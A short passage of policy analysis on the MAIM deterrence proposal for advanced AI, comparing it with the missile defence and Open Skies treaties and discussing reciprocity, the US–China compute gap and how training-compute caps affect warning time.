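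Hendrycks and colleagues cite the missile defence treaty and the Open Skies Treaty as models for stabilising MAIM. The missile defence treaty ended when the United States left. Open Skies lets its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, but the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021. It is still in force among more than 30 other countries, but the United States and Russia can no longer use it to watch each other.

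Reciprocity would be harder to maintain with AI. The superpowers agreed on their first limits when their arsenals were roughly equal, but the United States has five times China's share of the computing power counted by the UN AI Panel. If the United States cheated, China could resume its own projects but might never catch up. A third country could also develop advanced AI outside a US–China treaty, as China built missiles outside the US–Russian one.

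A strict limit on training compute would give other states more time to respond to a violation. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train and a state has 100,000 hidden H100s. Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, the state would break the rule after about three days but would need another nine months to finish the model. If the cap were 10²⁷ FLOP, the model would be complete by the time the state broke the rule. Even the stricter cap would give less warning each year, as better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train a dangerous model.
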